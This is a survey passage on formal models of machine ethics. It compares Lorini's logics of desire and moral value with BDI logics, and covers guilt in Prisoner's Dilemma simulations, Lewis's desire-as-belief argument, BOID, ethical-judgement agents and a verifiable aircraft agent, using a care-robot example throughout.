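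The results depended on the definition of ideality. In the version that followed Harsanyi and used the sum of the players' payoffs, agents with a sensitivity above 1 always cooperated and those below 1 always defected, whatever their partners had done. The less sensitive agents exploited the others and earned more on average. In the version that followed Rawls and used the payoff of the worst-off player, agents with high sensitivity earned more than those without guilt. Cooperating with a defector increases the sum of the payoffs but leaves the worst-off player with nothing, so Rawlsian agents stop cooperating with partners they expect to defect.

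An example with the earlier payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 shows why more sensitivity can help. Suppose two players with κ = 2 meet, and one cooperates in the first round while the other defects. Each expects the other to repeat its first move, so they swap roles in the second round. Each has then seen the other cooperate half the time, which is above the probability of 3/7 they need to cooperate, so both cooperate from the third round on. Two players with κ = 1 need a probability of 2/3, so after the same first two rounds they both defect forever.

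The population in Gaudou and colleagues' simulation never changed, so it could show only which agents earned more, although they concluded that Rawlsian values emerge "from an evolutionary point of view". Lorini and Mühlenbernd (2018) also modelled which types of agent would spread through a population. They first studied agents with different sensitivities to the Rawlsian norm who played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and learned by fictitious play. They then treated each repeated game as a single move in a larger "meta-game" and analysed it using evolutionary game theory.

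They found that high sensitivity to the norm benefits agents in the long term if they have time to settle into mutual cooperation. They also found that cooperativeness and sensitivity can evolve together in a population that starts with only defectors. The second result is more surprising, because under fictitious play, two agents that both begin by defecting never have a reason to stop, however sensitive they are.

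The simulations show that a concern for the worst-off can survive among self-interested learners under certain conditions. They can't show that guilt itself is useful, because agents that cared about the worst-off without feeling guilt would make the same choices and earn the same payoffs. The agents also play one simple game whose payoffs they know, and they can compare their payoffs with their partners' on a common scale, whereas a care robot would have to estimate how bad a night on the floor is for a resident and how bad a flat battery is for itself. A higher payoff also doesn't show that an ideal is morally right, since the designers of a care robot presumably want it to help a resident who can never do anything for it in return.

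Whether people feel guilt of this kind is an empirical question. Gaudou and colleagues distinguish moral guilt, about violating one's own standards, from guilt about disappointing other people's expectations, which many economists study. In *Guilt and Fairness*, Stringhi (2026) tested whether the second kind of guilt or a dislike of inequality better explains behaviour in a trust game, where one player decides whether to trust another, who then decides whether to share. When the experimenter doubled the trusting player's initial allocation, the rate of sharing fell from 44.1% to 20.3%. This fits a dislike of being worse off than the other player better than a fear of letting them down. A norm that favours the worst-off player might predict a similar fall, but the experiment did not test such a norm.

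The model also leaves out much of how guilt affects people. Cimpeanu (2023) notes that guilt motivates people to make amends, whereas shame makes them withdraw. In Lorini's formula, guilt is a fixed deduction from the payoff of a completed choice, and nothing the agent does later reduces it. A robot that left a resident on the floor would have a lower score, but it would need a further rule, such as a contrary-to-duty obligation, to make it go back and help her.

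## How moral-attitude logics differ from BDI logics

If the care robot did go back to help, it would have to keep trying until the resident was off the floor. BDI logics have formulas for this persistence, and Lorini's logics of desire and value mostly do not. But Lorini's logics can express why the robot aims to help her at all, which BDI logics leave to the designer.

| | BDI logics | Moral-attitude logics |
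|---|---|---|
| Primitive attitudes | Belief and goals, plus intention in Rao and Georgeff's logic | Knowledge or belief, moral values and, in most systems, desires |
| Where goals come from | The designer writes them down | Desires and values determine preferences, which determine goals |
| Conflict | Goals must be consistent with one another, and so must intentions | Values can conflict, and so can desires; weights or priorities may settle the conflict |
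| Closure under consequence | Whatever follows logically from a goal is also a goal | Valuing A does not imply valuing what follows from A; desiring A implies desiring A ∧ B |
| Time and commitment | Formulas state when an agent may drop an intention | Lorini's logic of evaluation has no time; Grandi and colleagues compare whole plans, but have no rule for keeping to one |
| What is left out | Why the agent has its goals, and whether the reason is moral | What holds the agent to its choice |

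There are exceptions. Desires can conflict in KARO, for example, and Su and colleagues gave up closure under consequence for goals.

### From desires and values to goals

Lorini calls the logic with moral sensitivity "BDI-like". It keeps the BDI idea that beliefs and motivation together explain an agent's actions, but adds a stage in which desires and values produce preferences. Preferences and beliefs then lead to a decision. According to *Logic of Desires*, Lorini's tutorial outline, the decision results in an intention about a present or future action.

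In the *Journal of Applied Logics*, Lorini defines A as a goal if the agent considers A possible and prefers A to be true, other things being equal. At a moral sensitivity of 5, the care robot prefers helping to recharging. Suppose it also prefers either one to doing neither. Helping is then a goal, because the robot prefers the world where it only helps to the world where it does neither, and these worlds differ only in whether it helps. Recharging is a goal for the same reason. The robot therefore has two goals it cannot achieve together, which BDI logics would forbid.

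Lorini calls a goal A *motivating* if the agent prefers every world where A is true to every world where A is false. At a sensitivity of 5, only helping is a motivating goal, and at 4 only recharging is. As with strong desires, an agent cannot have two incompatible motivating goals. The GOAL operator of BDI logic also rules out incompatible goals, so BDI formulas describe an agent only from the last step of Lorini's account onwards.

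Conflicts at the earlier stage can also have degrees. Dubois and colleagues assign any set of desires a "level of unacceptability", the counterpart of a level of inconsistency among beliefs.

This extra stage makes more work for designers, who have to score desirability and ideality separately even though the robot's choice depends only on the final order. If values turned out to be a kind of desire or belief, a BDI logic could represent them with the operators it already has.

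### Values as a kind of desire

Hume held that no belief necessarily accompanies a desire, even in a perfectly rational agent (Hájek and Pettit, *Desire Beyond Belief*, 2004). On the Humean theory of motivation, an agent uses its beliefs to work out how to get what it desires, but only desires move it to act. *A Treatise of Humean Nature* (Sinhababu, 2008) defends a strong version of the theory, on which every action requires a desire.

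*Desire as belief* (Lewis 1999, first published in 1988) discusses an apparent counterexample to the Humean view of motivation. A philosophy department has to choose between two candidates. Neiss is an old friend of one of the voters, and is sensible and cooperative. Meane is the opposite, but slightly better at philosophy. The voter reluctantly votes for Meane, believing that this would be good. An anti-Humean concludes that the belief moved the voter to act against desire. Lewis replies that there are two sorts of desire. The wish to have Neiss as a colleague is "warm", because the voter takes pleasure in the prospect, and the wish to hire the best candidate is "cold". He adds that Humeans never claimed that only warm desires can move people.

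The value that the care robot places on helping could likewise be a cold desire. Lorini's view is close to this. The difference is partly verbal, since Lorini reserves "desire" for warm desires, while Lewis uses it for whatever moves an agent.

A logic that used one operator for both desire and moral value still could not distinguish the care robot from a robot that desires to help and values recharging. It would also have no separate desires and values to weigh according to an agent's moral sensitivity.

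Values also need different laws from those of Lorini's desire operator. Under that operator, an agent that desires A also desires A ∧ B, for any B. If values obeyed the same law, a robot that valued lifting the resident would also value lifting her and breaking her arm. Under the same operator, an agent stops desiring whatever it comes to know is true. That is reasonable for a desire like thirst, but a robot that values the resident's safety should not stop valuing it once it knows she is safe.

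A Humean can answer by giving cold desires an operator with its own laws. That would work, but the operator would be Lorini's value operator under another name. Humeans may well be right that values are desires, but a designer who wants to explain the robot's choices, or to change how much its values count, still has to distinguish those values from its other desires.

### Values as beliefs about what is good

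The anti-Humean in Lewis's story suggests that to value something is to believe that it is good. This idea is attractive for machines because an agent can be uncertain of its beliefs and correct them in light of evidence. In Lorini's logic of evaluation, agents always know what they value and cannot wonder whether they value the right things.

Lewis argued that a precise version of the idea conflicts with decision theory. Let Å stand for "A is good", and let P be the agent's probabilities. The *desire-as-belief thesis* states that a rational agent desires A exactly as strongly as it believes Å:

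des(A) = P(Å)

Here des(A) is the strength of the desire, on a scale from 0 to 1. Since "desire" includes cold desires, the thesis covers moral values too. Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, set out a simple form of Lewis's argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The thesis holds both before and after the agent learns something.
2. Learning that A is true does not change how strongly the agent desires A. This premise is called *invariance*.
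3. After learning A, the agent believes Å to degree P(Å | A), the probability of Å given A. By the thesis, this is now the strength of its desire for A.
4. By invariance, the strength is the same as before, so P(Å | A) = P(Å). The truth of A must therefore have no bearing on whether A is good.
5. Even if this is so at first, the agent can usually learn something that makes it false.
6. Except in trivial cases, then, an agent that follows the ordinary rules of probability cannot satisfy both the thesis and invariance.

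For example, suppose the care robot does not know whether a nurse will wake the resident tonight (A), or whether it would be good if the nurse did (Å). At first it considers all four combinations equally likely. It then learns that A and Å are not both true, because waking the resident is good only on nights when she is due for medicine, and the nurse is busy on another floor on those nights.

| | Before | After |
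|---|---|---|
| The nurse wakes her, and this is good | 1/4 | 0 |
| The nurse wakes her, and this is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| The nurse does not wake her, and it would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| The nurse does not wake her, and it would not be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| P(Å) | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| P(Å given A) | 1/2 | 0 |

According to the thesis, the robot's desire that the nurse wake her now has strength 1/3. If the robot then learns that the nurse has woken her, it becomes certain that this was not good, and its desire falls to 0. Invariance requires the desire to stay at 1/3. Lewis kept decision theory and invariance and rejected the thesis.

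### Replies to Lewis

Invariance looks like the wrong premise to keep. In the example, the robot has learned that the nurse wakes the resident only when there is no good reason to, so it should value the waking less once it knows it has happened. Bradley and List make the general point that if the truth of A is evidence about whether A is good, an agent may reasonably evaluate A differently after learning that A is true. If it is not evidence, the argument fails.

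Bradley and Stefánsson (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, add that invariance contradicts the decision theory Lewis himself used. In that theory, which Richard Jeffrey developed, a statement's desirability measures how welcome the news of its truth would be. Suppose it is 8 points better for the resident to be safe than not, and news of what is already certain is worth 0.

| Probability that she is safe | Desirability of "she is safe" | Desirability of "she is not safe" |
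|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | −4 |
| 90% | 0.8 | −7.2 |
| Close to 100% | Close to 0 | Close to −8 |

The desirability of her being safe falls as it becomes more certain that she is safe. This is compatible with the view that goodness is objective, because only the numbers change, and the robot always ranks the worlds where she is safe above the others.

Lewis defended invariance by arguing that a completely specified world includes the truth about what is good in it, so an agent can evaluate that world without its own opinions about goodness. Bradley and Stefánsson answer that such a world would have to include a claim about its own goodness. One can accept claims like "it would be good if it rained tomorrow" without accepting self-referential ones.

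The thesis and invariance can also both hold. Bradley and List build each world from a complete set of facts and a complete set of evaluative truths, and multiply their probabilities. Learning a fact then never changes what the agent believes about purely evaluative matters. This does not help with the nurse, because whether waking the resident is good depends on a fact about her medicine. The method works best for complete descriptions of the facts, and Bradley and List consider the thesis least objectionable when it is restricted to these.

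Hájek and Pettit let the meaning of "good" depend on the agent's state of mind. Å then stands for a different proposition after each change in the agent's beliefs, so Lewis's proof no longer applies. Lewis had foreseen this reply and thought it too easy. Hájek and Pettit respond that some serious ethical theories do make "good" depend on the agent's state of mind, such as a form of consequentialism on which the right act maximises expected goodness by the agent's own probabilities. A robot built this way would be hard to audit, because anyone who found "helping is good" among its beliefs would need to know its other beliefs to understand it.

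*David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory* (Byrne and Hájek, 1997) suggests answering Lewis's argument by adopting a version of causal decision theory, or by holding that the argument applies only to extremely idealised agents. *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'* (Campbell, 2017) argues that Lewis's own principles refute one of the argument's assumptions. *Desire-as-Belief Implies Opinionation or Indifference* (Arló Costa, Collins and Levi, 1995) gives a further negative result, but Bradley and Stefánsson point out that it also relies on invariance. Collins showed in 1988 that a non-numerical version of the thesis conflicts with plausible rules for revising beliefs, so a modal logic does not escape the problem merely by avoiding probabilities.

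The simple thesis has another problem, which does not depend on invariance. Bradley and Stefánsson imagine that two friends, Ann and Bob, have fallen overboard. An onlooker is 99% certain that saving Ann would be good, and just as certain about Bob, but finds saving both about twice as desirable as saving one. The thesis then implies that the probability that saving both is good is about 1.98, but a probability cannot exceed 1.

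John Broome's alternative allows for degrees of goodness and equates the strength of a desire with *expected* goodness, which is the sum of the possible degrees of goodness, each multiplied by its probability. In *Desire, belief and expectation* (1991), Broome holds that this view is consistent with decision theory and that both Humeans and anti-Humeans should accept it. Bradley and Stefánsson agree that it is consistent with decision theory, as long as the contents of claims about value are not fixed.

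However, if Humeans can accept Broome's thesis, the thesis does not reduce values to beliefs. It requires a rational agent's values to match its beliefs, which makes sense only if the two could fail to match. A designer could add an axiom that the robot values whatever it believes to be good, but the logic would still need separate operators for belief and value to describe a robot that believes helping is good and is not moved to help.

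### Sen's ranking of rankings

Amartya Sen criticised economists for using a single preference ordering to represent a person's interests, welfare, moral views and actual choices all at once. A person with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool", he wrote (quoted in the blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality*, 2006).

In *Rational Fools*, Sen (1977) contrasted two ways people depart from self-interest. A nurse acts from *sympathy* if a resident's pain distresses the nurse too, so relieving it makes both feel better. Acting from *commitment* means helping because the nurse thinks it right, even if doing so leaves the nurse worse off. To represent commitment, Sen added *meta-rankings*, which rank whole preference orderings, so that morality concerns which preferences it would be better to have.

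A weighted sum of desires and values produces a single ordering of the options. For the care robot, this ordering puts either recharging or helping first, depending on the robot's moral sensitivity. A meta-ranking instead compares the ordering that puts recharging first with the one that puts helping first.

Suppose two robots have a moral sensitivity of 3. Both consider helping far more ideal than recharging, but both go to the charger. One would rather have preferences that put helping first, and the other has no such preference. The same formulas in Lorini's logic are true of both robots, because the logic treats moral sensitivity as a fact about an agent, not something the agent evaluates. Only the first robot has a reason to accept a software update that would raise its sensitivity.

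Sen also applied meta-rankings to the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Lorini's model of guilt, a player who is sensitive enough to guilt comes to prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperative partner. A player in Sen's account may still prefer exploitation, but judge that it would be better to prefer cooperation, and act as if they did. Such players satisfy their actual preferences less well than they could, and critics have objected that this only replaces one conflict with another.

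A meta-ranking does not determine a choice by itself, because the agent also needs a rule for which ordering to act on. It can also be very large. Without ties, three options have 6 possible orderings and ten have more than 3.6 million, so a designer could realistically rank only a few of them. A designer can combine the two approaches by using a weighted sum to generate orderings and a meta-ranking to decide which sensitivity is best.

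### Belief, desire and intention from two orderings

Values may need their own operator, but BDI operators might not need their own accessibility relations. Souza, Vieira and colleagues (2019), in *A Dynamic Preference Logic for reasoning about Agent Programming*, reconstruct belief, desire and intention from two rankings of worlds, one by plausibility and one by desirability:

- The agent believes A, given C, if A is true in all the most plausible worlds where C is true.
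- The agent has the goal that A, given C, if A is true in all the most desirable worlds where C is true.

Hansson's conditional obligation has the same form, but with a moral ranking in place of the plausibility and desirability rankings. Lorini's Dynamic Logic of Cognitive Attitudes also uses those two rankings, but defines desire by the worst worlds instead of the best. Souza and colleagues wanted desires to be consistent with each other so that they could build intentions from them. They compare their operator to an "overwhelming desire", which the agent always prefers to the alternatives.

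Intentions require more than the two rankings. Souza and colleagues start with *admissible* intentions, which the agent could reasonably adopt. If we leave out the condition C, an intention to achieve A is admissible when A is one of the agent's goals, A is true in some world of the model, and the agent does not already believe A.

Suppose the care robot considers three worlds equally plausible, and ranks helping (w3) above recharging (w2) and recharging above doing neither (w4). Helping is then an admissible intention. But so is *not recharging*, because the robot does not recharge in its most desirable world and does not yet believe that it won't recharge. The same problem makes pain a goal for the dentist's patient, since anything true in all the best worlds counts as a goal.

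Souza and colleagues use a *plan library* and a separate set of adopted plans to get from admissible to actual intentions. The library lists the plans available to the agent, with the conditions under which it can carry out each plan and the results. The set of adopted plans may include a plan only if the agent believes that the plan's conditions hold and its results are an admissible intention. The agent intends A if A is admissible and the agent believes that one of its adopted plans is feasible and would make A true.

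Requiring a plan removes some side effects from what the robot intends, depending on how the designer describes the plan's results. If the results of the plan for helping are "the robot helps and does not recharge", the robot intends not to recharge. If the designer lists only "the robot helps", the robot does not intend this, but the updated model then includes a world where the robot both helps and recharges, which is impossible.

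The test also checks each plan separately. Suppose the robot has enough charge to lift the resident or fetch her a blanket, but either task would drain its battery. It may adopt both plans if its most desirable worlds are those where she is up, she has a blanket and the battery is empty. Both plans are feasible now, even though carrying out one would make the other infeasible.

The reconstruction's main advantage is that it closely matches agent programs, many of which store beliefs and desires as ranked formulas, along with a set of adopted plans. Ranked formulas generate an ordering of worlds, as in van Benthem and Liu's work on norms. Souza and colleagues can translate a change of mind in the logic into an edit to the program's lists.

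One example is an agent that drops its intention to prevent A whenever it comes to believe A. The agent first raises the best worlds where A is true to the top of its desirability ranking, so that preventing A is no longer a goal. It then ranks all the worlds where A is true as more plausible than those where A is false.

If the desirability ranking also represented the robot's moral values, this procedure could wrongly change those values when the robot's beliefs change. Suppose the robot comes to believe that the resident will stay on the floor until a doctor arrives. It should stop trying to lift her, but the procedure also makes the best world where she stays on the floor as desirable as the best world where she is up. In Lorini's approach, the robot could stop trying to lift her and still value her being up.

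### Commitment over time

An ordering represents how an agent compares worlds, but not what it has decided. Suppose Ada and Ben have both fallen, and helping either would be equally good. One robot has decided to help Ada and is on its way. A second robot with the same beliefs and preferences is still deciding. Any attitude defined from the two orderings alone must be the same for both robots, although only the first has an intention.

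The set of adopted plans can record this difference, but Souza and colleagues' conditions do not allow the robot to adopt either rescue. Since the two are equally desirable, the best worlds include some where the robot helps Ada and some where it helps Ben, so neither "Ada gets help" nor "Ben gets help" is a goal. The robot could adopt Ada's rescue if it first moved the worlds where it helps her to the top of its ranking. But the ranking would then misrepresent its judgement, and if Ben's daughter asked why it had gone to Ada, the robot would report that helping Ada was better.

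The logic has no rule that makes an agent keep an admissible plan. Souza and colleagues define how an action changes the worlds, the facts and both orderings, but not which plans the agent has adopted afterwards. Their definition therefore leaves open whether a robot that has crossed the room still intends to lift the resident. A robot that discarded its plans after every step and chose new ones would satisfy all the logic's conditions on adopted plans. Rao and Georgeff's commitment strategies rule this out by using the operator "until" to refer to later moments.

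A designer could instead rank whole histories and give the robot a value such as "whenever it sets off to help someone, it eventually reaches them", which Grandi and colleagues' temporal formulas can express. This value would give the robot a reason to continue, but the robot would have to weigh it against all its other values each time it reconsidered. Bratman's agents have intentions partly to avoid reconsidering so often.

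Lorini's values could still determine when the robot should reconsider its plan. For example, its designers could have it keep its plan to lift the resident even as its battery runs down, but reconsider if it learns that lifting would injure her. The single-minded robot of BDI logic had no such moral reason to stop.

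## Adding norms and values to BDI agents

A BDI agent stores beliefs, goals and intentions, and chooses among plans that a programmer has usually written in advance. For a moral reason to make such a program stop lifting the resident, it has to enter at a specific step in the program's reasoning. Some builders add obligations to the rules that generate goals. Others have the agent judge or score its options before it acts, or consult a list of ethical concerns once its ordinary plans have failed.

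### BOID

Broersen, Dastani and colleagues (2001), in *The BOID Architecture*, gave an agent four components, for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. Each component contains conditional rules, such as "if a resident has fallen, the robot ought to help". The agent uses them as follows:

1. It starts with its observations, which no rule can override.
2. It applies belief rules until no more apply. A rule applies if its condition is in the set of statements derived so far and its conclusion does not contradict that set.
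3. It applies one rule from the next component, adds the conclusion to the set, and goes back to its beliefs to work out what follows.
4. When no component has anything to add, it sends the finished set, called an extension, to a planner.

An early conclusion blocks any later one that contradicts it, so the order of the components settles conflicts between them. Of the 24 possible orders, Broersen and colleagues consider the six that begin with beliefs. An agent that put desires first would be a wishful thinker. For example, it would conclude that it was going on a long vacation even though it could not get time off work.

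"Social" agents apply obligations before desires, and "selfish" agents do the reverse. Suppose the care robot has an obligation to help anyone who has fallen, a desire to recharge, and a belief that it cannot do both now.

| Step | Social robot (BIOD) | Selfish robot (BIDO) |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | A resident has fallen | A resident has fallen |
| First motivating rule | Obligation: it helps | Desire: it recharges |
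| Back to beliefs | So it does not recharge | So it does not help |
| Remaining rule | The desire is blocked | The obligation is blocked |
| Goal sent to the planner | Help | Recharge |

The position of the I also determines whether a duty can interrupt a plan, which BDI logic left open. If the social robot in the table had already formed the intention to recharge, it would apply that intention before the obligation and stay at its charger. A robot with the order BOID would leave the charger and help. But the order is the same for every duty, so the BOID robot would also abandon a rescue to fulfil a trivial obligation that conflicted with it.

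In the paper's own example, an agent intends to go to a conference and knows that a secretary has booked an expensive flight. The agent ought not to spend too much, but wants a good hotel. The social agent adds the obligation first and infers that it must stay in a cheap hotel. The selfish agent chooses the good hotel. (The printed code swaps the hotels in the two budget rules. The reported results fit the story, not the code.)

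The selfish agent's result shows a weakness. No rule states that an expensive flight and a good hotel together cost too much, so the obligation still applies by the paper's definition. The agent should therefore end up with a set that includes a good hotel, an expensive flight and "not too much money", but the published result omits the last item. BOID applies rules only from condition to conclusion, so a designer has to write the reverse rule separately.

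When the order does not resolve a conflict, a fuller version of BOID builds several extensions and selects one. Broersen and colleagues illustrate the need for whole extensions with the example of Al, who owes Bob one task and Chris another and cannot do both. If Al is not going to do Bob's task, he must also tell Bob. Even if the task is trivial, Al will look unreliable if he says nothing, so he should work out what each choice would commit him to before choosing. They list six ways to select an extension, including at random, and concede that all have drawbacks.

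### What BOID loses from the logic

Broersen, Dastani and van der Torre describe BOID as extending Richmond Thomason's logic of beliefs, desires and planning with obligations from deontic action programs and intentions from BDI systems. BOID treats obligations and desires as rules for deriving statements, whereas modal logic treats them as operators on statements. The derived statements go into a set called an extension, which does not record which attitude produced each one.

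Broersen (2020), in *How to make the BOID ethical*, illustrates this drawback with the dentist example. If an agent intends to see the dentist and believes that this will hurt, its extension contains both the visit and the pain, although the agent intends only the visit. If the agent merely wants to see the dentist, perhaps to look at the dentist's new car, the extension still contains the pain, although the agent neither wants it nor has any reason yet to expect it. BDI logics distinguish these cases by writing INTEND or BEL in front of each statement.

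Chisholm's example of the man who ought to help his neighbours is also a problem for BOID. Suppose he intends not to help, and his obligations and intentions have equal priority. BOID then produces two extensions, but Broersen accepts only the one where the man neither helps nor says that he will. Putting intentions before obligations selects that extension, but it also lets any earlier plan override any duty.

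Another criticism of BOID is that it does not represent the reasons for its priorities. Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2022), in *BOID*, consider someone who has promised to meet a friend for lunch and passes a drowning child on the way. A designer can give the rule about the child a higher priority, but the agent has no access to the designer's reason. Their revised architecture adds rules that link purposes to actions, such as "in order to save a life, you ought to help" and "in order not to break a promise, you ought to meet your friend". The agent can then explain its choice better by citing the value of saving a life, though someone still has to decide that saving lives takes priority over keeping promises.

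BIO agents, developed by Guido Governatori and Antonino Rotolo, use defeasible logic to reason about beliefs, intentions and obligations. In this logic, a stronger rule can defeat the conclusion of a weaker one. Normative BDI agents keep the usual plan library and use obligations, permissions and prohibitions to choose and customise plans. For example, a ban on entering bedrooms at night might change the care robot's route without making it give up its errand. Such norms come from outside the agent, so they are closer to the care home's ideals in deontic logic than to moral values the robot itself holds.

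### An ethical judgement in four steps

*Ethical Judgment of Agents' Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier, 2016) separates two questions that BOID's obligations combine. A "theory of the good" classifies actions as moral or immoral, and a "theory of the right" determines what to do all things considered. For instance, stealing is immoral on most theories of the good, but a theory of the right may allow a starving orphan to steal an apple.

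Their agent forms a judgement in four steps:

1. *Awareness.* It turns the state of the world into beliefs and desires.
2. *Evaluation.* It works out which actions would satisfy a desire and which it is able to perform.
3. *Goodness.* It compares the actions with its moral values and moral rules. A value comes with a description of what supports it, as giving to a poor person supports generosity. A rule labels an action or a value in some situation, as in "killing a human is immoral".
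4. *Rightness.* It tests each action against several ethical principles, each of which returns a yes or a no. A ranking of the principles then selects the rightful action.

Their first example adapts Benjamin Constant's objection to Kant. A fugitive is hiding in B's house. The pursuer, who means to kill him, asks B where the fugitive is and threatens to kill B too if B does not cooperate. B's moral rules are to prevent murders and not to lie, and B wants no trouble with the pursuer.

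| B's options | Does a moral rule or desire support it? | Is it free of any moral prohibition? | Does it satisfy the doctrine of double effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lie | Yes | No | No |
| Refuse to answer | Yes | Yes | Yes |

B ranks double effect first, the absence of prohibitions second and the presence of a reason third. Telling the truth ties with refusing on the first principle, but refusing wins on the second. Without a rule for breaking ties, both options would count as most rightful, and B would face a dilemma.

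This example does little to test the ranking, because refusing satisfies all three principles and would be chosen under any order. The table's entry for double effect is also doubtful. Double effect requires a proportionately grave reason for allowing a bad effect, and it is debatable whether B's own safety is grave enough to justify giving up the fugitive. The paper enters "yes" without showing how an agent would compute it.

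The second example is a working program about Robin Hood, written in answer set programming. Robin desires to court Marian and to steal from anyone rich, and he considers it moral to be generous to the poor. Paul is the only poor person. Robin ranks six ethical principles, which Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues explain in words in *Models for ethical autonomous agents* (2017). His favourite requires an act that is possible, desired and moral. The second allows a moral act that he does not desire, and the third allows a desired act that is not particularly moral, as long as the act has no immoral consequences in either case.

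No available act satisfies the first principle. Giving to Paul satisfies the second, so it is the rightful act. Stealing from Prince John, stealing from Peter and courting Marian all satisfy the third. If Robin's second and third principles were swapped, the program would recommend theft and courtship equally, since its moral rules do not class stealing from the rich as immoral.

### Judging other agents

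An agent can use the same four steps to judge another agent's behaviour. In a *blind* judgement, it uses only its own beliefs, values and principles. In a *partially informed* judgement, it replaces some of these with the other agent's, such as the other's beliefs or professional code. In a *fully informed* judgement, it replaces them all, and so checks whether the other agent has followed that agent's own ethics.

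Little John gives money to Peter, whom Robin believes to be rich. In a blind judgement, Robin finds this unethical. But Little John believes that Peter is poor and Paul rich, and when Robin repeats the judgement using those beliefs, he finds the act ethical. This excuses Little John in the same way as the misinformed anaesthesiologist, and again the system does not assess whether he should have checked his beliefs.

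The program's blind judgement is also harsh, because it labels an act unethical whenever Robin would not have chosen it. Little John would have been judged the same way for courting Marian or for waiting, so the label does not distinguish wrong acts from acts that are merely not the best.

This design implements two of Lorini's formal attitudes, desire and moral value, and keeps them separate until the last step, as Lorini does. Lorini's agents value states of affairs and rank worlds, whereas this agent applies values and rules to an action in a situation and ranks principles. Evaluating actions makes it easy to encode a professional code of conduct, which mostly consists of rules about actions. However, the agent judges one short-term action at a time and has no degrees of desire or rightness, so the care robot could not represent the difference between a mild wish to recharge and an urgent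 one.

Earlier value-based BDI agents were closer to modal logic. In a 2006 system described by Boissier and colleagues, Wiegel specified agents by combining the BDI model with a logic of obligation, knowledge and action, and implemented them in JACK, a commercial agent language. Coelho and da Rocha Costa objected that obligations alone could not capture moral agency, and proposed an architecture with separate layers for moral judgement and emotion.

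### Scoring plans by expected emotions

In *Emotional Range in Value-sensitive Deliberation*, Battaglino, Damiano and Lesmo designed agents that choose plans by how they expect to feel afterwards. The agents were intended as characters in interactive stories, so they are supposed to behave believably rather than ideally.

Each value has an importance, a degree to which society shares it, and a list of conditions that violate it. When one of the conditions becomes true, the value is "at stake", and the agent adopts the moral goal of restoring it. The agent then scores every plan for its moral and individual goals:

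score = (joy + pride) − (distress + self-reproach)

Joy comes from the individual goals that the plan achieves and distress from those it prevents. Pride comes from values the plan restores, and self-reproach from values it violates. The agent calculates the strength of each emotion by adding up the importance of the goals or values concerned, multiplying by the plan's probability of success and dividing by the effort. For values, it also adds the degree to which society shares them.

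In the paper's example, Max wants a chocolate candy and can steal Mary's or ask her for it. Suppose the candy has an importance of 0.8, both plans take an effort of 1, and stealing succeeds with probability 0.9 and asking with probability 0.5.

| Max's value of honesty | Score for stealing | Score for asking | Max's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance 0.9, shared to degree 0.6 | 0.9 × (0.8 − 1.5) = −0.63 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | Asks |
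| Importance 0.2, shared to degree 0.1 | 0.9 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.45 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | Steals |

This is a weighted sum like Lorini's, with emotions as the common scale for comparing desires and values. A strong enough desire can again outweigh a value, but here that is deliberate, because people sometimes act against their principles, for example by stealing chocolate.

Other features look like mistakes. Every term is divided by the effort, so extra effort raises the score of a plan that does more harm than good. If Max could only steal, he would prefer a theft that took twice the effort, because it would score −0.315 instead of −0.63. He would also prefer a theft that was less likely to succeed. He would go through with the theft because the published algorithm selects the plan with the highest score even if all the scores are negative, so a designer would have to add "do nothing" to the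 list of plans.

Adding a value's social degree to its importance to the agent also weakens unpopular convictions. Both numbers range from −1 to 1, so if Max holds a value at 0.9 and society rejects it at −0.9, the sum is 0 and he can violate the value without self-reproach. In Lorini's logics, by contrast, a value's weight depends only on the agent.

After acting, the agent compares what happened with its goals and values, and may feel further emotions towards others, such as admiration, gratitude or anger. It admires another agent's act only if the act was meant to restore a value they share, but it reproaches an act for its effects, whatever the motive. Unlike guilt as Lorini defines it, self-reproach in this model doesn't depend on how much better the agent could have done, so an agent in an unavoidable dilemma will reproach itself whatever it chooses, which seems true to life. Battaglino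 and colleagues left implementing and testing the model to future work.

Cointe and colleagues object that values and desires should be kept separate so that an agent can explain how it reconciled them. This criticism is only partly fair, because the design distinguishes moral goals from individual ones. But its final score is a single number, so Max could explain his choice only by listing every term that went into it.

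### Aircraft with a ranked list of concerns

In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues built an agent to control an unmanned aircraft. They wanted evidence that a regulator could use to certify it, so they kept the ethical reasoning simple enough to check. They wrote it in Ethan, their own extension of an existing BDI language. An Ethan agent selects its plans as follows:

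1. The agent normally uses plans from its library, which its builders assume to be ethical and to comply with the Rules of the Air.
2. If no plan applies, or those it has tried have not worked, it asks an external planner for new ones. The planner labels each plan with the ethical concerns it might violate.
3. The agent chooses the most ethical plan according to its *ethical policy*, a ranking of concerns by how bad it is to violate them.

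When the agent compares two plans, the one whose worst violation is less grave is the more ethical. If their worst violations are equally grave, the agent counts the violations at each rank, from the gravest down, until it finds a difference. This resembles the quantitative version of Grandi and colleagues' ordering.

A retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot helped devise three scenarios. In one, the aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up for take-off. A manned aircraft is crossing the runway ahead, and an airport employee has strayed onto the ground to the right.

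| Route | Concerns at risk, ranked from 1 (least grave) to 4 |
|---|---|
| Turn left | Damage to itself (1), damage to the runway lights (2) |
| Turn right | Damage to itself (1), hitting a person (3) |
| Continue straight on | Hitting a manned aircraft (4) |

The agent turns left. In another scenario, an aircraft approaches head-on. The policy ranks a collision as worse than breaking a Rule of the Air, such as the requirement to turn right.

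The concerns work like obligations or moral values ranked by priority. Dennis and colleagues compare them with contrary-to-duty obligations, but point out that those take effect only after a violation, whereas all the concerns apply at once. The larger departure from the logic is that the agent consults its policy only when its ordinary plans fail. A care robot with a working library plan for recharging would follow it past a resident on the floor, unless a programmer had written an exception.

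*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) studies a design without this limitation. A separate "governor" predicts the outcomes of the robot's options, and a safety and ethics logic removes the options with worse outcomes. The quality of the robot's choices therefore depends on how accurate the predictions are.

### What the verification proves

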